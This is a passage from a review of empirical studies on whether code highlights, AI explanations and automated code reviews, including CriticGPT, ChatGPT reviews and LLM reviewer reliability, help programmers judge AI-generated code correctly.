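For the other highlights, the researchers recruited nine more programmers to repair the same completions, with tests to check their work. Six people worked on each completion, and the tool highlighted a token if at least four of them had changed it. In the base 7 task, it highlighted only the stray zero. In a task about finding the most common word in a text, it highlighted exactly the two errors. Both methods highlighted almost the same amount of text in total (205 and 203 characters), so the comparison is about where the highlights were placed.

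| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (limit of 10 minutes) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Other tokens left unchanged | 79.3% | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Workload, out of 100 | 49.5 | 46.4 | 43.5 |
| Usefulness of the highlights, out of 7 | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

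Low-probability highlights brought no measurable benefit. Programmers with the edit-based highlights were significantly faster than those with low-probability highlights (p = 0.003), but there was weaker evidence that they were faster than those without highlights (p = 0.066). With the edit-based highlights, 44% of people ran out of time, compared with 70% in each of the other conditions. The differences in tests passed and in workload could be due to chance, though a study this small could easily have missed a real improvement.

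The study did show that well-placed highlights change which code people edit. Tokens that other programmers had edited were left unchanged 53.5% of the time without highlights and 35.3% of the time with them. Highlighting low-probability tokens made hardly any difference (76.8% and 73.9%). Participants seem to have realized that those highlights were no use, and one saw so many of them that "it was noise, so I completely ignored it".

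The researchers acknowledge that the edit-based result is close to a best case. A real tool would not have six people's repairs to a completion before highlighting it for a seventh. It would have to learn from records of past edits and predict which parts of *new* code someone will change. The experiment is therefore good evidence that programmers use accurate highlights when they get them, but it provides no evidence that a tool can produce them. Even with highlights based on real repairs, participants passed only half of the tests on easy problems, partly because their time was limited. Some said they could see where to look but not what was wrong there.

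A deeper weakness of edit records is that they contain only the mistakes people notice. If most programmers leave the `startswith` check alone, a model trained on their edits won't highlight it. Highlights also can't mark missing code, such as the handling of the unusual input in the base 7 task. Three of the nine people with edit-based highlights submitted the incomplete repair, about as many as in the other groups, but they did so after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 minutes without highlights and 9.1 with the low-probability ones. These groups are tiny, but several participants said they took the absence of a highlight to mean that the code was correct. One said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted".

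In interviews afterwards, participants disliked a single score for the whole completion because it didn't show them where to look, and nearly all of them disliked exact percentages on individual tokens. Many wanted the tools to give reasons. When participants ranked the three tools, 13 of the 30 put the edit-based one first, but the rankings mostly reflected how good the code was in the task they did with each tool.

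### Better scores for single lines

*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) explains that finding faulty lines is much harder for a tool than scoring a whole program, because the few faulty lines sit among many correct ones, often in a program that is partly right.

Gros and Devanbu compared several ways of estimating whether each line of AI-generated code is right. They gave GPT-4o 1,775 programming problems, and it solved 46% of them. When a solution failed its tests, they used two stronger models to search for the smallest repair that would make it pass, and counted the lines that the repair changed as wrong. If the models found no repair, the researchers used a known correct solution where one existed. The estimation methods had no access to the tests. The skill scores below were calculated after Platt scaling.

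| Basis of the estimate | Skill, all problems | Skill, code from real projects |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest token probability in the line | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| How much of the line recurs in five more attempts | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o's own rating of each line | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| A trained classifier that reads another model's internal state | 0.19 to 0.22 | 0.05 to 0.08 |

Token probabilities again have almost no skill, even though their calibration error after scaling was only 0.01. This is a clear case of bucket collapse. The other methods do much better. A skill of about 0.2 is slightly higher than the rescaled score's skill in the ten-function example, where the score separated the functions into a group that was 80% right and one that was 40% right. Skill at that level could plausibly help someone decide what to read first.

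In the second column, classifiers trained only on other kinds of problem lost most of their advantage on code from real projects, and GPT-4o's ratings of its own lines became nearly useless there. Repeated attempts held up best, but the method requires generating everything six times. It also relies on the model's mistakes varying between attempts. If the model writes the `startswith` check in all five extra attempts, the line gets the highest confidence score.

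GPT-4o is now an old model. Gros and Devanbu also did not test their scores on programmers, but they cite the experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues as a sign that developers would benefit. The highlights in that experiment were far more accurate than any these methods would produce, so the benefit at a skill of 0.2 is unknown.

### Highlights with explained alternatives

HILDE, a tool by Anaya González and colleagues, highlights places where the model made an important choice. When the user clicks on one, the tool lists other code the model could have written there and briefly explains each difference.

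HILDE starts from *entropy*, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over the possible next tokens:

entropy = −Σ *p* × ln *p*.

If one token has nearly all the probability, the entropy is close to 0. If four tokens are equally likely, it is ln 4, about 1.39. Entropy alone has the same flaw as token probability, since a choice between four variable names counts as very uncertain. HILDE therefore has the code-writing model continue the line from each alternative token, and a second model compares the result with the original. The second model classifies the difference as significant, minor or incorrect and rates its importance from 0 to 1. HILDE adjusts the entropy with these ratings, so that a choice between a weak and a strong way to protect passwords scores higher than a choice of variable name.

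Eighteen people, 16 of them students, did two security-related tasks with HILDE and two with an ordinary assistant built on the same code-writing model. The ordinary assistant could show up to five complete alternatives, without highlights or explanations. The researchers asked participants for code they would be comfortable publishing, but didn't tell them to focus on security.

| | Ordinary assistant | HILDE |
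|---|---|---|
| Average number of vulnerabilities | 3.89 | 2.67 |
| Share of the 42 deliberate security repairs | 29% | 71% |
| Average time before accepting a suggestion | 36 seconds | 76 seconds |
| Average time per task | 396 seconds | 515 seconds |
| Confidence in the solution, out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.4 |

Code written with HILDE had 31% fewer vulnerabilities (p = 0.01), the clearest improvement in code quality in any of these studies. Participants took longer with HILDE, although the difference in total time was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). One participant said, "I don't really think about the security of my code", but added that seeing the options was a reason to pick a safer one.

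It is hard to say how much of this came from the highlights, because HILDE also offered secure code one click away, which the ordinary assistant often didn't. In the password task, the ordinary assistant suggested only a weak method, and every solution written with it was insecure in that respect. The researchers had also tuned HILDE's instructions slightly towards security, the kind of fault the study counted. Testing a version with alternatives but no highlights, and another with highlights but no explanations, would show which part mattered. The study also didn't measure how often HILDE drew people's attention to code that was fine. Three participants found HILDE overwhelming at times, though workload ratings did not differ significantly.

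Anaya González and colleagues also conclude that participants judged the correctness of their code more accurately with HILDE. However, participants' confidence was practically the same with both tools. Their code was better with HILDE and so came closer to matching their high confidence, but their ability to tell good code from bad may not have changed. The paper also describes significantly higher trust in AI-generated code with HILDE, which contradicts the averages it gives, 3.39 with HILDE and 3.72 without.

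One of the four tasks was a version of `open_safe`. With HILDE, participants often replaced the bare `startswith` check with an alternative that blocks `/safedir/../etc/passwd`. But none of them chose the function that also follows symbolic links, which are files that redirect to another location, so a link inside `/safedir` could still lead anywhere on the computer. One participant did fix both vulnerabilities, using the ordinary assistant and the documentation.

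## Whether explanations improve accuracy or only raise trust

Programmers who tried highlights often also wanted the tool to explain its reasons. An explanation can help them check the tool's judgment, but it can also just make that judgment more convincing. Two experiments outside programming suggest that the second effect is common. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people working alone answered 37.0% of hard questions correctly. That rose to 49.8% when they saw an AI's answer and 48.8% when they also saw its explanation. The explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations led people to follow an AI more often. The increase came largely from cases where the AI was wrong, and people's accuracy barely changed.

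Programmers might respond differently because they can compare an explanation with the code it describes.

### An AI reviewer that was always right

Gao and colleagues gave 34 people nine pull requests, each with a GPT-4o recommendation to accept or reject it. The advice came in three versions, and participants saw three pull requests with each. One version showed only the recommendation. Another added five to ten review comments on topics such as naming, edge cases and correctness, averaging 320 words per pull request. The third included the comments and also highlighted parts of the code. Hovering over a highlight showed which code had prompted a comment, why it mattered and how it affected the recommendation. These inline explanations averaged another 473 words.

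| | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons | Verdict, reasons and inline explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (Hoffman scale), out of 5 | 3.41 | 3.77 | 3.99 |
| Decisions that matched the AI's, of 102 | 68 (66.67%) | 91 (89.22%) | 79 (77.45%) |
| Average time per pull request | 164 seconds | 148 seconds | 166 seconds |

Only two of these differences are statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People trusted the fullest version more than the verdict alone, and they agreed with the AI more often when they saw reasons alone than when they saw only the verdict.

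The explanations made the tool's advice seem more reliable without making it more accurate, since all three versions gave the same recommendation for each pull request. Participants' answers differed significantly between versions when they were asked whether they could count on the tool "to be correct all the time", and the fullest version scored highest.

Participants probably didn't read much of the extra text. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, the comments and inline explanations would take more than three minutes to read. Participants spent less than that on each pull request, including the time they needed to read the code and write a reason for their decision. Some of the extra trust may therefore come from seeing that detailed reasons were available.

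Gao and colleagues suggest that agreement fell from 89% to 77% because more detail gave reviewers more to dispute. Participants' comments offer some support, since everyone who questioned the AI's rationale did so when shown the fullest version. One participant found the AI's argument plausible but thought it contradicted its recommendation to reject the change, and accepted the change, which the study counted as a mistake. But remarks about the AI made up only 3.42% of the reasons participants gave, and the fall in agreement was not significant after correction (p = 0.063). The faulty shuffle, which paired some pull requests too often with one version, could also explain part of the fall.

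### Why agreement cannot show better judgement

The AI's recommendation always matched the project's decision in this experiment, so agreeing with the AI counted as being accurate. Giving people reasons raised their accuracy from 67% to 89%, but this doesn't show that they judged the code better, because they could have scored 100% by always agreeing with the AI, without reading any code.

Suppose instead that the AI had been right about 80% of the pull requests. The table uses the observed rates for right recommendations and invented rates for wrong ones.

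| | Right recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations followed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 67% | 67% | 60% |
| With reasons, if they only persuade | 89% | 89% | 74% |
| With reasons, if they also expose mistakes | 89% | 40% | 83% |

In the second row, accuracy rises by 14 points even though people are no better at telling right advice from wrong. The results fit the second and third rows equally well.

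The paper suggests that short reasons may be enough when a team wants quick decisions that match the AI's. That goal makes sense only if the team already knows the AI is nearly always right, in which case it may not need a person to make the decision.

### A wrong assertion that looks right

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues showed programmers both correct and incorrect assertions. The programmers saw each function with its description and assumed that the function worked. An assertion was incorrect if it could raise an error when the function had returned the right result. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones.

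The function with the largest gap between the two rates was `common`, which takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. This is its incorrect assertion, with one variable renamed. Here `ret` stands for the function's result:

```python
assert ret == sorted([v for v in l1
                      if v in l2 and ret.count(v) == 1])
```

Suppose the first list is `[1, 1, 2]` and the second is `[1, 4]`. The function correctly returns `[1]`. The assertion then goes through the first list one element at a time:

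1. The first 1 is also in the second list and appears once in the result, so the assertion keeps it.
2. The second 1 meets the same two conditions, so the assertion keeps that too.
3. The 2 is not in the second list, so the assertion drops it.

This produces `[1, 1]`, which does not equal `[1]`, so the assertion reports an error in a function that is working properly.

The assertion is wrong because of the condition `ret.count(v) == 1`. This looks like the check for repeats, but it counts elements in the *result*, which has no repeats, and does nothing about repeats in the first list. A reader who compares the assertion with the function's description phrase by phrase will find something that seems to cover "shared", "sorted" and "without repeats". Neither of the two examples in the description has a repeat in its first list, so the assertion passes both. Only 10% of the programmers who saw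 this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct one recognised that it was right.

Programmers who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted one. Careful checking may help, but finding a fault also gives people more to think about, so the difference doesn't show that slowing everyone down would improve their judgement.

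Ten more programmers talked through their reasoning while judging five assertions each. In 18 of the 29 cases where they decided that an assertion was wrong, they worked through an example that made it fail. In 14 of those 18, they already suspected a problem and used the example to confirm it. Waiting for a suspicion before trying an example works badly for `common`, because the assertion gives little reason for suspicion until someone tries a list with a repeated element. Participants relied at least partly on gut feeling in 12 of the 50 judgements, and seven of those 12 were wrong.

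### What the average hides

Pooling all the judgements gives a *d′* of about 0.6, which is weak discrimination. But this calculation ignores differences among programmers and functions, and the figures for the five functions in the follow-up study show that the differences between functions can be large.

| Function | Accepted the correct assertion | Accepted the incorrect assertion | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
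| `common` | 92% | 90% | 0.1 |
| `has_close_elements` | 77% | 82% | −0.2 |
| `match_parens` | 18% | 18% | 0.0 |
| `choose_num` | 61% | 40% | 0.5 |
| `any_int` | 82% | 25% | 1.6 |

Most programmers accepted both assertions for `common` and `has_close_elements`, and most rejected both for `match_parens`. Discrimination was close to zero on all three functions, but the bias differed in direction. The overall tendency to accept therefore probably depends a good deal on how an assertion reads, and can't be just a fixed habit of saying yes.

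The clue that an assertion is wrong can be small, as in the one for `has_close_elements`. The function checks whether a list contains two numbers closer together than a given limit. The assertion compares only numbers with different values, when it should compare numbers in different positions. Given two copies of 2.0, the function correctly returns true, and the assertion fails. The fault in the assertion for `any_int` was easier to spot because the assertion left out a requirement stated in the function's description, that the numbers must be integers. Phrase-by-phrase comparison works well for that kind of fault.

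These five functions are not a random sample, because Kaufman and colleagues chose the first three for having the largest differences between their two accuracy rates, which favours functions with low discrimination. The study also collected only about 14 judgements per assertion on average, and different people judged the correct and incorrect versions, so a few different answers would change any row considerably. The pooled *d′* is less noisy, but it tends to understate how well a typical programmer can tell right from wrong when readiness to accept an assertion varies between people or functions. It also assumes that impressions of right and wrong assertions vary by the same amount.

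### What comments did to accuracy and confidence

The same experiment tested whether explanations help, using four kinds of comment that described the assertions. The two most relevant here are *exact* comments, which matched the assertion, and *under-specified* comments, which left out part of it. For the correct assertion about `common`, the under-specified comment described the result as sorted and containing shared elements, but left out that it had no repeats.

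Contrary to their prediction, Kaufman and colleagues found that programmers with comments, even exact ones, were not measurably more accurate than those without. The effect of comments also didn't differ between correct and incorrect assertions, so there was no sign that comments just made people accept more assertions.

Under-specified comments were the most harmful. The odds of a correct judgement were 42% lower with them than with exact comments (p = 0.037), roughly equivalent to a drop in accuracy from 67% to 54%. Programmers were also more confident with under-specified comments than with no comment (4.25 versus 3.99 out of 5, p = 0.005).

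These two results use different baselines. Accuracy was 54.3% with under-specified comments and 62.7% without any, but Kaufman and colleagues describe that difference only as anecdotal. The experiment therefore doesn't firmly show that an incomplete comment makes people both less accurate and more confident than no comment. The result for accuracy is also fairly fragile, because it is one of several comparisons and the researchers did not correct for multiple testing.

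Programmers spent about 115 seconds on an assertion with an exact comment and 94 seconds on one without a comment, but their accuracy did not measurably improve. The study may have missed a moderate gain because it analysed only about 720 judgements, or roughly 144 for each kind of comment. Even if all the judgements were independent, a comparison of exact comments with no comments would have had less than a 50% chance of detecting an improvement of ten percentage points.

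An exact comment accurately describes the assertion, but the assertion may be wrong. If it is, the reader still has to notice that it doesn't match what the function should do. A reader who can follow the Python can already get the same information from the code.

### Comments and how much code programmers use

Comments can also affect how much generated code programmers use. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) gave each of 173 programmers one of five problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. The programmers spent up to ten minutes writing their own solution in JavaScript. They then saw ChatGPT's solution, with or without comments, and could use all, part or none of it.

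Li and colleagues measured adoption by comparing the submitted code with ChatGPT's, ignoring comments and using both exact line matches and a plagiarism detection tool. Programmers adopted more of the code when it had comments (β = 0.336, p = 0.027). Expertise had no measurable influence on this effect, although the researchers had expected experienced programmers to need comments less. The programmers' stated attitudes to AI coding tools did not predict how much code they adopted.

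The effect is modest. The reported test implies that comments and expertise together explained about 5% of the variation in adoption. ChatGPT wrote the two versions of each solution in response to separate prompts, so the code may have differed as well as the comments.

More importantly, every solution was correct. Adopting more of this code could reduce under-reliance, but participants had no chance to accept faulty code. Li and colleagues suggest that experienced programmers may take comments as a sign of quality. Comments would be a poor guide to the quality of generated code, because a model can just as easily add tidy comments to a faulty function, as with the false comment on `open_safe`. Li and colleagues' advice that tool makers add comments to increase adoption is therefore risky. Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that comments help programmers spot faults, so adding them might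 also increase the use of wrong code.

### Whether better explanations would help

Many of the explanations in these experiments came from older models, and Kaufman and colleagues deliberately made some of theirs misleading. Better explanations might improve people's judgement more. A better explanation can be one that describes the code correctly, shows how the model actually reached its result, or makes that result easier to check.

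*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, separates *plausible* explanations, which convince people, from *faithful* ones, which reflect what actually influenced the model. A convincing explanation can be unfaithful, and a faithful one can accompany a wrong answer. Suppose a model wrongly approves `open_safe` because the function checks how the path begins, and gives that as its reason. The explanation is faithful, and it exposes the fault to readers who know that `..` later in the path can lead outside the allowed directory, but it reassures everyone else.

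*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations generally help to predict how the models will behave, although about 7% of explanations from leading models were highly misleading. Its tests included moral dilemmas and medical data. Such predictions could help a developer over many decisions, for example by showing that a reviewing tool never checks for symbolic links, but they are less useful for deciding whether a particular function is correct.

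Explanations of code also contain mistakes. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined the development of a program written entirely by AI. Claude's statements were accurate 91.1% of the time when it explained how existing code worked and 79.4% when it proposed a design fix. About one in every four or five responses contained at least one inaccuracy. These figures come from a single program.

Removing such mistakes may not be enough. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked marketing and sales workers to find flaws in eight AI-generated analyses of a fictional television company's sales. A Llama model wrote and ran the code, but participants saw only a description of its methods and results. The researchers had checked each description and corrected it where necessary to make sure it was faithful, complete and suitable for people without technical training.

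Participants also had good reasons to be careful. A notice on every task warned them that the AI often made mistakes, and they had to restate the AI's method before listing any shortcomings. The three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 base pay. Yet the ten participants in the first survey did not consistently find any of the flaws, and each missed some that could have led to bad business decisions.

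Several of the flaws required no programming knowledge to notice. One task asked how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. The AI tested only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed. Most participants did not notice that an explanation of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, although people who work in marketing know that holidays affect sales. Participants were better at noticing errors in the description than omissions from it.

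`open_safe` has a fault of this second kind. The explanation "Opens the file if its path begins with /safedir" is accurate, but the reader has to realise without its help that the function should also work out where the path really leads. A programmer is more likely to know this than a marketing manager.

Virk and Liu then gave new analyses to 18 other people, with the method set out in clear steps. For half of the tasks, participants also saw two alternatives to each step. Eight of nine people who saw only the steps noticed the pricing flaw, compared with four of nine who also saw alternatives. But on four other tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws. Those flaws were not directly related to the alternatives, so the extra material may have made people think harder in general, or the pattern may be due to chance.

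Every analysis in both surveys contained a flaw, so Virk and Liu can't show whether a format improved judgement or just produced more complaints. Some complaints were mistaken, such as one participant's wish to use more of the data for testing a model than for training it. Because participants couldn't see or run the code, the study is weak evidence about programmers who can do both.

### Explanations that add information

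In *Beyond the Traceback*, Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026) asked 103 programmers to repair one short Python program each. Some saw Python's own error message, and others saw a short or longer explanation written by a small Llama model. Participants rated the short explanations as easier to understand and less demanding than Python's messages, but neither the short nor the longer explanations significantly improved their success at repairing the code.

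| | Python's message | Short explanation | Longer explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired by less skilled programmers | 6 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 5 of 12 |
| Repaired by more skilled programmers | 15 of 22 | 18 of 22 | 19 of 21 |
| Repaired by all | 60% | 71% | 73% |

Moraru and colleagues conclude that explanations can feel better without making people better at debugging, but their results are also compatible with a useful improvement. With about 35 people per group, the study had only about a one-in-six chance of detecting a true rise from 60% to 71%.

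Explanations might matter when the error message points to the wrong line, as Python's did for one of the four programs. The explanations for that program identified the real cause. Among more skilled programmers, two of six repaired it with Python's message, and nine of eleven did so with an explanation. Less skilled programmers showed no such difference, and all of these numbers are very small. Still, the result fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they let people verify something, since a correct location gives a programmer something new to check and a clearer version of the same message may not.

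*Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (2023) tests this more directly, using a tool called AutoSD. The tool proposes a cause for a bug, tests it by running the code or inspecting values in a debugger, and then suggests a repair. It shows the developer each proposed cause and the test result. Twenty people, 14 of them students, each judged six repairs, with explanations for three. Some of the repairs were wrong. People judged the repairs more accurately with explanations (p < 0.05) and took about as long as without them.

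With explanations, accuracy rose on both of the incorrect repairs to real-world bugs, so participants weren't simply accepting whatever AutoSD explained. For one of these repairs, AutoSD tried to inspect a line that the test never reached, then suggested that the test was wrong. Few participants called that explanation helpful, but those who saw it judged the repair more accurately, perhaps because it showed how little support the repair had. On another problem, accuracy fell with the explanation, and the people who answered wrongly had accepted AutoSD's reasoning without much scrutiny. Only ten people judged each repair, about five of them with the explanation, so the results for individual repairs are weak evidence.

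## Whether automated reviews help people find more defects

An explanation gives developers a reason for a verdict they have already seen, while an automated review can also point out a fault they had not noticed. But a review can also report faults that don't exist, or distract developers from the ones it missed. It helps only if developers find more real defects with it than they would alone, and false alarms don't cancel out that gain.

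### How OpenAI trained a critic

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI turned a GPT-4 model into a critic called CriticGPT. Given a programming question and an answer, CriticGPT quotes pieces of the code and comments on each. The researchers trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs, a second model (the *reward model*) learns to predict the ratings, and further training makes the first model more likely to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

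Critiques are hard to rate. People who can't find the bug themselves may be impressed by an obscure false claim, and they won't notice if a critique leaves the bug out. The researchers therefore paid contractors to plant bugs, so that raters would know at least one thing a good critique should mention:

1. A contractor edits an AI-written answer to add a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if they had caught it in review.
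2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the code. It should miss the bug in at least one of three attempts, or the bug is too easy.
3. The same contractor ranks three AI critiques of the altered code, along with their own description of the bug.
4. The reward model learns from the rankings, and the critic trains against the reward model.

To compare finished critics with people, raters looked at four critiques of the same code side by side, without knowing who or what had written them. They also saw a description of the known bug. On scales from 1 to 7, they judged whether each critique mentioned that bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it contained a nitpick or a fake problem, and how good it was overall. The researchers turned these comparisons into Elo scores, a system from chess in which

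chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400)).

A lead of 91 points means that raters prefer A about 63% of the time.

### Bugs caught and bugs invented

In McAleese and colleagues' study, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of comparisons on naturally occurring errors in ChatGPT's code (a 95% interval would run from roughly 58% to 67%). On planted bugs, they preferred AI critiques more than 80% of the time, and CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs than the human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per example. McAleese and colleagues think the human reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know some of the libraries or the bugs were hard.

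The CriticGPT study is the strongest early evidence for written critiques. Its result for natural errors is more convincing than its result for planted bugs, because CriticGPT had trained mostly on planted bugs. But a person had already caught each of the natural errors, so the test left out the bugs that everybody misses.

CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent problems than people did. One of its sample critiques concerns a version of `open_safe` that works out the absolute path before checking it with `startswith`. That version blocks `/safedir/../etc/passwd`, but the critique is correct that symbolic links and similarly named directories (such as `/safedir2`) could still get through. The critique also includes an exaggerated warning that opening the file in read mode "could create unintended vulnerabilities", although that choice is harmless.

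Longer critiques catch more bugs and invent more of them. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance after training. For each piece of code, they generated 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + length bonus × number of comments.

Raising the bonus in four steps increased the average number of comments per critique from two to five, and the main version averaged four. The researchers plot the resulting rates of caught and invented bugs as a curve and say they don't know which point on it is best.

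Whether long critiques are better than short ones depends on how much time they save and whether their false claims mislead developers. Suppose, as a made-up example, that across 100 faulty functions, short critiques identify 60 of the bugs and report 20 that don't exist, while long ones identify 75 and report 60 that don't exist. The long critiques catch 15 more bugs but make 40 more false claims. If a developer needs six minutes to dismiss each false claim, that adds 16 minutes per extra bug caught, which is well worth it if the bug would take two hours to repair later. Long critiques are much less worthwhile if the developer believes some of the false claims and changes correct code.

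Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, and more than people working alone. Their critiques contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, but more than critiques people wrote unaided. The contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own.

All of these results concern the quality of written critiques. In a test closer to a developer's real decision, McAleese and colleagues gave contractors one correct and one incorrect solution to a hard competition problem, and 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. AI critiques of both solutions did not significantly improve their choices. The critic was an early version that usually couldn't find the bugs either.

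### Twenty-nine developers with a head start

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, counted the defects reviewers found. They planted 48 issues in 12 small Java and Python programs, and 29 developers (28 of them working professionals) wrote 72 reviews in over 50 hours of recorded work. Some reviews started from scratch. Others started from a ChatGPT review, which developers could edit, cut or extend. The rest started from a review that named every planted issue, which the researchers had written themselves but presented as automated.

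| | No automated review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| Issues reported, including unplanted ones (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time in minutes (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence, out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers kept 89% of the issues in ChatGPT's reviews. This made their own reviews longer, but they found no more of the issues planted in the code. The additional issues were mostly minor. When two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, the planted issues averaged 2.2 and ChatGPT's additional ones 1.6. In one program, ChatGPT praised a method's logic and suggested adding code comments to explain it. In another, it missed that a conversion to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of 16.

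The automated review also affected where people looked. Developers who started from one mostly commented on the lines it mentioned, whereas those who started without one spread their comments more widely and differed more from each other. ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average, and developers working alone found half of them. If developers who started from ChatGPT's reviews had also found half of the remaining 58%, they would have reached about 71%, but they reached only 50%. This comparison is rough, because the issues ChatGPT missed may have been harder for people too, but it suggests that developers searched the rest of the code less thoroughly when they started from ChatGPT's comments.

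Tufano and colleagues warn that their study may be too small, and their results support this. The best estimate is that ChatGPT's review made no difference to the odds of finding a planted issue, but the 95% interval runs from about half to twice the odds. Someone who finds 50% of the issues alone might therefore find anywhere from 33% to 66% with the review. The differences in time and confidence could also be due to chance, so the study gives no sign that the automated review saved time but doesn't prove that it made reviewing slower.

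The complete review was always right, like the AI recommendations in Gao and colleagues' experiment, so the 100% figure shows that people accept good comments, but not whether they can tell them from bad ones. No one checked how many of ChatGPT's comments were false, so it is unclear whether keeping 89% of them was sensible or careless.

### Do the two studies conflict?

| | McAleese and colleagues | Tufano and colleagues |
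|---|---|---|
| Task | Write a critique of a short AI answer | Review a program of 75 to 528 lines |
| Faults | Usually one known bug | One to seven planted issues, most of them about maintainability |
| Tool | A model trained to write critiques | ChatGPT with a one-sentence prompt |
| Main comparison | AI critiques against human ones | People with and without an automated review |
| Outcome | Raters' preferences; whether a critique names the known bug | Share of planted issues in the final review |

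People used automated reviews similarly in both studies, although the headline results seem contradictory. They kept many of the comments they were given but found few of the known faults that those comments had missed, so their final review named about as many known faults as the one they started from. Developers who started from ChatGPT's review added about five issues of their own on average, but few of these were planted. Starting from CriticGPT's critique helped contractors because CriticGPT found more bugs than they did, whereas starting from ChatGPT's review did not help developers because ChatGPT found slightly fewer of the planted issues than they did alone. Developers who started from the complete review reported nearly all of the planted issues.

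If this pattern holds generally, an automated review helps people find more of the important defects only when the tool finds more of them than people would alone. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after reviewers have submitted their own comments. Reviewers should then still find what they would have found alone, but this approach can't save them time, and it wasn't tested in the experiment.

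### Automated review at a company

*Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) studied a GPT-4 review tool at Beko, a home appliance maker, in 2023 and 2024. In the three projects it analysed, developers marked 73.8% of the tool's comments as resolved, meaning they had made the suggested change. The average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes.

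The 73.8% figure is probably too high, because developers had to label every comment, and Cihan and colleagues acknowledge that some may have chosen "resolved" for comments they hadn't acted on. Acting on a comment also doesn't show that the comment was right. One developer complained that the mistakes the tool reported were sometimes "not mistakes at all".

The average closing time combines projects that changed in opposite directions. Two became slower, while the third became about twice as fast, going from 6 hours 6 minutes to 3 hours 7 minutes. In that third project, human reviewers' comments also fell from 0.37 to 0.08 per pull request. The tool may have already dealt with the problems people would have raised, or people may have stopped looking. One survey respondent described the second possibility, saying reviewers assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written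 it". Because this was a before-and-after comparison, other changes in the projects could also explain the differences.

A randomised trial at Meta gives firmer evidence that checking AI output takes reviewers time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that reviewers spent 5.5% longer on a change when they saw AI-written fixes for the problems they had raised. The slowdown disappeared when Meta collapsed the fixes on the reviewer's screen and showed them only to the code's author.

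Tools have improved since then, but 54% of developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that AI review comments were incomplete at least half of the time. Incomplete comments matter more than occasional false alarms for people who rarely look beyond the comments.

### How reliable the reviewing model is

Like a person, a model reviewing code can accept incorrect code or reject correct code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models matched pairs of correct and incorrect programs and asked them to judge, without running any code, whether each program met its written requirement. On one set of 164 pairs, GPT-4o rejected 43 correct programs and accepted 4 incorrect ones when it answered only yes or no. When it also had to explain its answer and propose a repair, it rejected 120 correct programs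 and accepted no incorrect ones.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a milder version of this. When asked for explanations and repairs, it rejected more correct programs (36.0%, up from 26.2%) and accepted fewer incorrect ones (0.6%, down from 2.4%). Its discrimination, calculated as *d′*, rose from about 2.6 to 2.9, but that difference depends on three programs. The fuller request therefore seems mainly to have made the model stricter. Another model became more lenient on the same programs when it had to explain its judgments.

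Nearly half of the reasons models gave for rejecting correct code were vague claims that the logic was wrong, often with no example of an input that would fail. Another 14% were based on invented requirements. Even when models rejected incorrect code, their diagnosis could lead a developer who trusted it to repair the wrong thing. On the same set of programs, GPT-4o described the visible symptom correctly in 98% of these cases but identified the type of bug in only 59%.

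Jin and Chen greatly reduced false alarms by running both the original program and the model's proposed repair on the benchmark's own tests. Correct programs pass those tests by design, so a team without such tests should expect a smaller reduction.

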